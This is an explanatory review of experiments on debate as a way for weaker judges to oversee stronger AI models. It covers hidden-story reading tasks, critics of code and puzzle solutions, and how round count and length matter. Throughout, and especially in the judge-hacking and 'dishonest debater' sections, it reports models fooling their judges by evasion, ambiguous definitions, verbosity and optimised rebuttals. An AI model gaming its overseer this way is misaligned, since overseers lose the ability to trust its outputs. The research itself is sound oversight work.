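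Most of the encouraging results for debate come from a single reading task, in which debaters can show the judge genuine quotations from a text the judge cannot read. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, the gains are smaller and less consistent. It is therefore unclear how much of the gains on the reading task come from debate itself and how much from quotations that debaters cannot forge.

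### A story the judge cannot read

The task uses QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues took questions about public-domain science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, or about 6,300 tokens. They kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. They kept two of the four possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers most often rated the best distractor, and assigned one to each debater.

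The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote. Software highlights text that comes from the story, so the judge can tell which quotations are genuine. Under the limits that Michael and colleagues set, one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. General knowledge doesn't help much with an invented plot, and in 91% of their debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

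Researchers call this set-up information asymmetry. It stands in for the gap between a very capable system and its overseer, and its advantage is that the experimenter knows exactly what the judge lacks. The debaters and judge can even be copies of the same model. But a future system will probably differ from its overseer in reasoning ability too, and this task doesn't test that difference.

A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story, and both sides can usually find quotations that seem to support them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reproduces a debate about why a family is travelling through space. One side quotes a character who looks forward to having many children in a new community, and concludes that the family are missionaries. The other quotes the grandfather's boast about making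 a hundred million dollars, and concludes that they are travelling for money. Both quotations are genuine, so the judge still has to work out which one bears on the question and what the debaters have left out.

### Human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous, and the experimenters estimated that even a judge who knew the story would have scored about 92.5%.

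The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with samples this small the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. The mix of participants also changed between February 2023, when the team started collecting debates, and June, when it devised consultancy.

Judges did better in debate although they saw less of the story. Consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined, and consultancies also ran longer. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a capable opponent doesn't challenge it, whereas judges have little reason to believe a consultant's claim without a supporting quotation.

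They also read through the cases that judges got wrong, about 25 in each condition, and tagged the causes, often more than one per case. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent would have quoted. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Some judges also ended the debate too soon.

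Michael and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism, since a more skilled honest debater would not miss the evidence. That is plausible, but a more skilled liar would also be better at exploiting intuitions, and we can't tell from the tags which improvement would matter more.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 used only about a quarter of the space it had for quotations, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was a repeat. It was also worse at deceiving judges. A dishonest GPT-4 consultant fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for a dishonest human consultant. For debate to work, the quotations therefore had to be well chosen as well as genuine.

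### Model debaters

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found that debate had a clear advantage when models were the debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo and selected the best of 16 candidates for each argument. A tool compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled it verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

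The final human test had 21 judges and 47 questions, and produced 953 verdicts across all protocols.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

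The 60% for people without help comes from a separate, smaller set of questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a bit over 60% of the accuracy gap between judging with no information and judging with the full text.

The causes of error were similar to those with human debaters. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the correct side had chosen its quotations badly, often repeating a quotation instead of finding a new one. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence.

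These models are several generations old, so the numbers are best read as historical results. The stories are also freely available online, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model acting as judge might already know them from its training data. A repeat with current models would have to deal with this problem.

### Does winning more lead to more truth?

Developers would train debaters to win rather than to inform, so it matters whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament of 20 debaters, made from four language models by varying the number of candidate arguments and by having a model criticise and revise its drafts. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions,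 judge accuracy rose with the debater's tournament rating.

People were also less accurate when judging debates between the weaker models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than when judging GPT-4-Turbo debates.

Khan and colleagues used the same model to select arguments and to judge them, so the selection was partly tailored to the judge. When they used a different model to select the arguments, judge accuracy fell and was less closely linked to persuasiveness.

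Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate. They first taught it to imitate transcripts from the two earlier studies. It then debated copies of itself, and training favoured whichever of two alternative speeches left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The debater's training used no answer key. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

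After training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by four points. Training a consultant in the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

The behaviors the two models learned suggest why. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant's figure varied a lot. Of the quotations in the trained consultant's second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first. Debaters' win rates under the judge they trained against also had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates under a judge they had never trained against. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the habits of one particular judge.

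In this task, a good way to persuade the judge is to find better passages, and the correct side usually has more of them to find. Persuasiveness and accuracy rise together because both depend on skill at finding good passages. The link could well be weaker in tasks where there are no passages to find.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) rated five debaters on a range of text tasks. When the tasks involved an article hidden from the judge, stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On text questions with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were close together, and so were the judge's scores. Picking the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

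Training these models to be honest may also exaggerate the correct side's advantage. Khan and colleagues found that models often gave in when defending a wrong answer, especially on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They note that if the wrong side always gave in, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would still be useless against a model that was willing to lie or didn't know the answer.

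### When nothing is hidden

Before choosing QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden texts. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. GPT-4's arguments did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2. They recommended QuALITY as a test bed partly because debate worked there, so debate's success on that task is little evidence of how often it works in general.

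The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used a wider range of tasks. Three of the nine have an article that only the debaters can read. Five are text questions with nothing hidden, ranging from school arithmetic and formal logic to graduate-level science, and one combines text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

On the hidden-article tasks, debate beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Developers should therefore let the judge read the source when there is time, and use debate when the source is too long.

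On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than when it answered directly.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

The two judges in the middle are closest to the judges debate is intended for, because they are weaker than the debaters but can follow them. The benefit was small or absent for these judges. Switching from simultaneous to sequential turns made no significant difference.

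The team also read 24 of the strongest judge's mistakes. In 11 of the 12 on logic problems, the judge made a logical error itself, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Nothing in this set-up could prove an inference invalid, in the way that a quotation tool can confirm that a sentence is in a story.

Debate had one benefit that average accuracy doesn't show. In a variant that Kenton and colleagues called open debate, one debater argued for the answer it believed and an opponent argued for the other. When the first debater was wrong, judges caught the error much more often than when a consultant was wrong, but they also doubted correct answers more. That could still be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the mistake. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage, because developers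 tune models to answer questions and rarely to judge arguments.

The human judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues saw only arguments about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with no source text or quotations. Debate still raised their accuracy to 57.6%, which is not far above chance but suggests that argument can help people even when they can't check it. The questions differed from those in QuALITY, so the gap between this result and the 88% there doesn't measure how much quotations help.

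Carro and colleagues also asked other participants about a related fact after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, a difference chance could easily produce. Among model judges without artificial prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change just short of statistical significance.

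### A critic who checks better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. Their judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution, which is either a coding-contest program or an answer to a visual grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A critic then reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. The judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

They score the judge by macro-F1. For correct solutions, let P be the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and R the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Then

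$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who accepts every solution would score only 0.378 if 60.8% of them were correct.

Debate beat open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic, on three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gains ranged from 7 to 16 points, with the 7-point gain coming from a rerun of one pairing with a simpler judge prompt. The other two pairings showed no detectable difference.

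In the three successful pairings, the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone was not enough for success.

Results with a larger judge support this explanation. On the coding problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced a 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family. The score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy but stayed at about 0.835 with debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3 because the better judge depended less on debate to reach the right answer.

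Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on competition mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy on five of the eight pairings. They also published scores for a judge who sees only the solution, a baseline that is in some cases harder to beat than consultancy.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Debate | Debate minus solution only |
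|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
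| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

In mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy in mathematics comes from undoing this harm. Debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pairing, but the judge would have done just as well with the solution alone.

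A commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge for accepting and rejecting in balanced proportions, which could overstate debate's advantage. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy. Debate's gains over consultancy were about 11 points for both logic pairings, 7.6 for the successful coding pairing, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the two mathematics pairings. The improvement is therefore real, but in all five pairings it is smaller than the gain in macro-F1.

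The evidence is less clear on whether the judges checked the critic's objections or deferred to them. In the successful pairings, between 91% and 100% of the correct verdicts in debate showed the judge working through the problem for itself, compared with 31% and 53% in the other two pairings. But these rates exclude incorrect verdicts. On the coding problems, the 35-billion-parameter judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on the harder problems, which accounts for some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concede in the post that much of the judging is probably rubber-stamping.

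The critic is free to agree with the proposer, and the same commenter called the arrangement a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. A judge can safely rely on a critic that is trying to be accurate. But if training rewards the critic for getting solutions rejected, a judge who defers to it will reject good ones.

### Quotations or debate?

Some evidence suggests that debate helps judges mainly by giving them quotations. Khan and colleagues ran their protocol with quotations only, with arguments only and with both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Adding free argument to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) conclude that verification contributes more to the QuALITY results than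 argument does. The small gains on tasks without a hidden text are consistent with this conclusion.

Verified quotations alone don't explain the results, however, because consultants used them too. A GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 54% with a consultant, barely better than the 48% it scored with no help. Human consultants showed their judges more of the story than debaters did, yet their judges made more mistakes than those who saw debates. The quotations-only test removes the debaters' commentary, but it is still a form of debate because two opponents choose evidence against each other.

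Arnesen and colleagues come closest to separating the ingredients. They showed the same judge one-sided speeches in different combinations, all with verified quotations.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who is right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
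| A debate, in which each side can answer the other's opening | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from hearing both sides, before either side replies. The other two may not come from replies either, because the debaters, unlike the consultants, had trained against an opponent. On this evidence, judges in the reading task benefit from having an advocate for each answer search the story for support. These experiments detected little added benefit from the exchange of arguments, which the 2018 proposal relied on to expose lies.

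Hearing more one-sided advocacy doesn't always help, though. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the coding problems, each defending its own solution, one judge improved by a statistically insignificant 2 points and the other got worse by almost 6. For the stronger of these pairings, a critic who examined the solution did better. The judge could already see the full problem but had no reason to doubt a particular line of code, and a second consultant defending a different solution didn't provide one. A critic can provide one by naming an input on which the program fails, which the judge can then trace through the code. The failing input serves the same purpose as a verified quotation, except that the judge has to do the checking.

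Training may also bring out benefits that experiments with prompted models miss. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could read everything and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself, slightly more than the model could at the start of its training. A critic would probably have been of little use at that stage because the judge and the model were so close in ability. As training continued, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. The critic limited judge hacking, a benefit that cannot appear in a test with untrained debaters.

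Outside reading comprehension, debate designers need a substitute for the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, but add that a model may know things from training that it can't trace to any source. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues doubt that such a tool will be available when people oversee systems much more capable than themselves. Even in QuALITY, where a text of about 7,000 tokens contained everything needed, some true answers were hard to prove by quotation. This was a factor in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong.

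## How many rounds, and whether the judge may ask questions

A debater who leaves the decisive quotation out of its opening may still produce it later if the opponent objects or the judge asks. Designers control these opportunities by setting the debate's depth and interactivity. Depth is the number of rounds in which debaters can answer each other's earlier turns. Interactivity is the judge's ability to steer the exchange by asking questions or saying what she doubts.

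The number of rounds and the judge's ability to ask questions are both distinct from a debate's length, though experiments often change length along with them. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, each further round added up to 300 words and a chance to quote new passages, so a difference in results between one round and three could come from the replies, the extra text or the extra evidence. When turns are simultaneous, a one-round debate contains no replies, because neither debater has seen the other's argument.

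### Early experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Writers had 500 characters for each argument and picked one to three short passages as support. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the whole story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the chosen passages, or with both the passages and the arguments.

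Workers were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. The median worker took 54 seconds with the passages and 57 seconds with the passages and arguments. Three seconds is too short to read two arguments of up to 500 characters each, so many workers must have skipped the arguments or read less of the story.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed to help because each writer worked without seeing the other side. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they therefore added counter-arguments, each attacking one of the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, answered once after the arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each answer and could abstain.

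| When judges should abstain | What they saw besides the story | Correct, first answer | Correct, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless 60% sure | Passages | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Unless 60% sure | Passages and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Unless 75% sure | Passages | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Unless 75% sure | Passages and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

The 4.1-point rise in the last row may owe little to the counter-arguments, since judges who saw no arguments improved by 3.4 points over the same interval. With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments nor the second round had a significant effect on accuracy. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, because raters gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10.

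Michael and colleagues, whose judges did benefit from debate a year later, suggest several reasons for the difference. The earlier debates had at most one rebuttal, so the writers never had to defend themselves for long. The judges couldn't ask questions. They could also skim the story, which left only a small knowledge gap for the arguments to fill. But Michael and colleagues changed all of these features at once and also used experienced debaters, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered. The small knowledge gap is the most likely reason, because later experiments found that very short debates do help judges who cannot open the story.

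### Letting the judge decide when to stop

In the 2023 experiment, the judge chose after every round whether to continue. Each extra round cost her a little. If p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she continued, her score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

The 0.05 penalty is small, equal to the difference in expected score between a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure and one who is a little over 82% sure.

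Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies 4.0. Each round of human debate raised the first term of the score by an average of 0.09, which was more than the penalty for the round, while each round of human consultancy raised it by only 0.01. Consultancy judges scored −1.24 on average. They would have done better to answer 50% at the start and leave, which scores −1. The same was true for judges of debates between copies of GPT-4, which ran for 3.8 rounds with almost no average gain per round.

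Judges stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they changed their minds, so neither debater could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose requiring one more round in both situations. That seems sensible, but there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages represent roughly six debates and two. They also don't show how often judges who stop after one round are right, and judges may mostly stop that early on easy questions.

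The possibility of another round may matter even when the judge doesn't use it. A debater who lies in an open-ended debate risks having to defend the lie, and Michael and colleagues think this made the arguments more reliable from the start. If so, counting only the rounds played underestimates the value of allowing more rounds. Their experiment included no fixed-length debates that could test this.

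### One round against several

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on the hidden-story task. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed roughly level. They still used three rounds in their main experiments, so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second round and the opponent could answer in the third.

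Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong side became more persuasive as the debate went on, partly because the right side chose its quotations poorly. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing the debaters' candidate arguments were, its ratings fell in later rounds for the wrong side and rose for the right side. The later rounds may have contained useful material that only a stronger judge could follow. Length could also explain the weaker judge's decline, because six rounds can run to 1,800 words.

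Other experiments with model judges also found little benefit from replies. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and detected no significant effect. Debaters took turns simultaneously by default, so a single round contained no replies. Elasky and colleagues deleted the rebuttals from their debates about code and grid puzzles, and the judge did just as well with only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening position, which supplied nearly all the benefit of debate.

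In a different task, essay grading, *MADRAG* (2026) reports that a judge gave more stable scores after one exchange between an advocate and a sceptic than after two. The paper suggests that longer exchanges introduce drift and contradictions that the judge has to sort out.

These experiments were all inference-only. Kenton and colleagues call their result a mildly negative sign for debate training, but add that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what their opponents said earlier. The one small test of this is by Arnesen and colleagues, who trained an additional model for one-turn debates. Judges were as accurate with it as with the model trained for two turns, although they saw less of the story. But the debater was a small model, and two turns leave little room for a long line of attack.

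### Questions from the judge

A judge who can ask questions should be able to direct the debate to whatever she is least sure about. Michael and colleagues gave judges 750 characters per turn for questions and showed the debaters each judge's current probabilities. They had no condition without questions, so they could not measure whether asking questions helped.

Khan and colleagues found, to their surprise, that human judges were equally accurate whether they commented after each round or only read the finished transcript. With roughly 240 verdicts per protocol, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point difference in either direction. Interaction lowered accuracy for model judges. In that test, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and several models judged the resulting transcripts, so the other judges read answers to questions they had not asked.

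There is little evidence from other tasks. Kenton and colleagues left interactive debate out of their 2024 study because of Khan and colleagues' result. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions in preliminary runs with one model, saw no significant effect and dropped them.

The judge's questions seem to matter more in consultancy than in debate. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as consultancy went on, and they suspect that repeated questioning made the judges less inclined to believe the consultant. In a debate, the opponent already has a reason to ask difficult questions, and usually knows the story well enough to ask better ones than the judge would.

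### How a dishonest debater uses free-form exchange

Questions help only if the debaters have to answer them. In human trials that Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI in late 2019 and described in 2020, two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

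The early debates were free-form, with turns of up to 350 characters. They didn't work reliably even when able, motivated judges could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a case. The dishonest debater would ignore awkward questions, call them unclear or reply with new ones. The debaters often repeated their most appealing points instead of narrowing down the disagreement.

Barnes and Christiano then made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before, as in the prime-counting game. This exposed a different trick, exploiting ambiguous words. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the honest debater challenges the lower range, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5; if the honest debater challenges the upper range, it lists 5 and 7. Each list looks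 correct on its own because "between" can include 5. The debate follows only one of the ranges, so the judge may never notice that 5 was counted twice.

An honest debater could expose this by asking for a definition first. This was harder in the physics debates. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could include or exclude the trapped air, and it could refer to the volume under the water or to the effect of the weight. Explaining which meaning the opponent had used earlier, and why it mattered, could take more text than a turn allowed.

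Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question copies of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave the same name to a different format, based on circuits. In the prime example, the copies don't know which range the honest debater will go on to challenge, so they can't pick the convenient meaning. If they put 5 in only one range, the count for the other range is wrong. If they put it in both, the two counts can't simply be added. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

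Cross-examination adds depth without adding much length, because the questioning happens outside the main debate and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. In the idealised theory, it expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and Christiano said the method seemed promising in several worked examples, but they were revising the rules too quickly for a statistical comparison. Since a human debater can't be copied, they had people go back to the disputed point, settle the definition and replay the debate from there. This procedure depended on good faith.

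They also worried that training might never settle into a stable strategy, because a debater would do best by giving answers that agree with those of its own copies but that its opponent can't predict. Cross-examination doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem either.

### Optimising a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal

Most experiments on depth measure judge accuracy. The best-of-N study by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead measures proposer accuracy and does so without training a model. It compares a judge who sees only a proposed solution, one who sees the solution and a critique, and one who sees the solution, a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

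For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge reads every debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the judge's probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".

The researchers imitate training by best-of-n selection from these pools, with repeats allowed among the n draws. If a pool has N items ranked from worst (1) to best (N) for the player who is choosing, the chance of ending up with the item ranked r is

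$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

A larger n means stronger optimisation. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the chosen solution is among the ten highest-scoring 89% of the time.

The selection is nested, meaning the calculation starts with the last turn and works backwards. It finds how well each critique would do against the rebuttals, then how well each solution would do against the critiques, and finally which solutions the proposer would choose. A made-up tree with two solutions, two critiques of each and no rebuttals shows the steps. The entries are the proposer's scores.

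| Solution | No critique | With critique 1 | With critique 2 | Average over critiques | Critic keeps the better of two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Incorrect | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Without a critique, the judge scores the incorrect solution higher than the correct one. A proposer that keeps the higher-scoring of two draws therefore ends up with an incorrect one three times out of four. This is a small example of judge hacking, since optimisation lowers the proposer's accuracy from 50% to 25% while raising its average score from 0.70 to 0.75.

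With ordinary critiques, the correct solution has the higher average score, and the same proposer is right 75% of the time. If the critic also optimises, both scores fall but their order stays the same, so accuracy is still 75%. A rebuttal could undo the improvement by persuading the judge to reject the damaging critique. If that raised the 0.10 to 0.70, the incorrect solution would again have the higher average and accuracy would return to 25%.

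### What happened on code, puzzles and proofs

In Arcadia Alignment's main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles), and miniF2F-Lean (proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step). The team chose questions that Sonnet solved more than 5% but at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

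| Task | Optimising the proposal alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rises, accuracy falls | Accuracy rises, win rate falls | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| miniF2F-Lean | Judge hacking appears | Accuracy rises, win rate falls | Accuracy falls, win rate rises |

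The pattern was similar with several other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The pattern conflicts with the earlier null results on rebuttals, at least for code and puzzles. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues tested whether rebuttals improved verdicts on ordinary solutions, while the Arcadia team looked at which solutions win after optimisation, including those best at fooling the judge.

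More rounds also use more computation, which could by itself explain the gains. The team therefore gave proposers extra thinking before they answered, up to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on Lean.

The control matches how many tokens the strong model writes, but not how many the judge reads. In a separate check on LiveCodeBench, the team let the judge reason before answering. Reasoning helped mainly when there was no critique, and the judge still gained more from the stronger model's extra rounds than from its own reasoning.

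Accuracy on Lean fell while the win rate rose, which suggests that rebuttals were getting bad proofs accepted. A plausible reason is that the judge could not run the proof checker. When a critic said that a lemma didn't exist and the proposer insisted that it did, the judge could rely only on its own memory of Lean's library. On a programming problem, by contrast, the judge can at least follow a trace of the code. Another plausible reason is that the rebuttal prompt forbade the proposer to concede.

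### Why a better critic made no difference

Optimising either the critic or the rebuttal had almost no effect on proposer accuracy. An ordinary prompted critique gave most of the benefit. Optimising the critic seemed to help slightly on LiveCodeBench when there were rebuttals, but the effect was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The team notes that an optimised critic may matter only after the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one, which may not have happened in these experiments.

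The method also favors the ordinary critic, whose score for a solution is an average over 50 critiques and so is much less noisy than the verdict of a single debate. A follow-up posted under the study separates the effect of averaging from the effect of choosing the most damaging critique. It attributes a large benefit to averaging and little to choosing, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from several independent critiques of a solution than from one longer argument about it.

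The average also combines questions with different results. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, a stronger critic helped because it could work out an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critic found no such input, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

One transcript shows how much the judge relied on the critiques' calculations. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and two critiques tested it on a centre with two branches of length one. According to the weak critique, the answer should be 6 and the program was right, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The judge's estimate fell to zero with a stronger critique, which put the answer at 4 and concluded that the program was wrong.

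The correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches a new branch. After that, returning to the centre and stepping out again takes two moves and has an even chance of reaching the other branch, so finding it takes four more moves on average. The program was wrong, but so was the counterexample that convinced the judge. A critic that made a similar arithmetic error might have persuaded the judge to reject a correct program.

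In the main experiments, this judge gave its verdict in a single token. This let the team read off exact probabilities, but the judge couldn't reason in writing and so had no room to check the sum. The debaters had no hidden reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

The method's cost explains the small number of questions and some of these choices. Each question required about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500. The calculation also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a trained model would learn on one problem and reuse on the next.

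### When another round is worth having

Another round adds evidence when it gives the judge something new that she can check. This could be a new passage from the story, a step-by-step run of a program on the disputed input, or a definition that the opponent can no longer change. The first critique often does this because nobody has yet challenged the solution, but rebuttals do it less often. If a debater repeats an old quotation, or insists on a fact about Lean that the judge can't look up, the round adds no evidence but may still win them the debate.

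Judges differ in how much of a long exchange they can use. Additional rounds made Khan and colleagues' weaker judge less accurate, whereas a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, so a designer can't assume that a weak judge needs more debate or less. The designer can test this by removing the last round and checking whether accuracy changes, then repeating the test as training continues, since debaters may learn to use that round to present better evidence or make better excuses.

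## Limits on length

More rounds usually mean more words, but a designer can also limit the words directly. The right limit is hard to choose. A critic who has found a subtle error needs room to explain it to a judge who could not have found it alone, but a critic who has found nothing can use the same room to raise many objections. If the judge tends to believe whoever writes more, training will teach debaters to write more.

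### Judges who favour longer arguments

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer contributions whatever their content. Khan and colleagues encountered it while trying to improve their debaters. When a debater revised its drafts in response to another model's criticism, its arguments grew longer and won more often, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had also improved. They therefore held a tournament between six debaters, which were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the debaters' ratings rose with word count.

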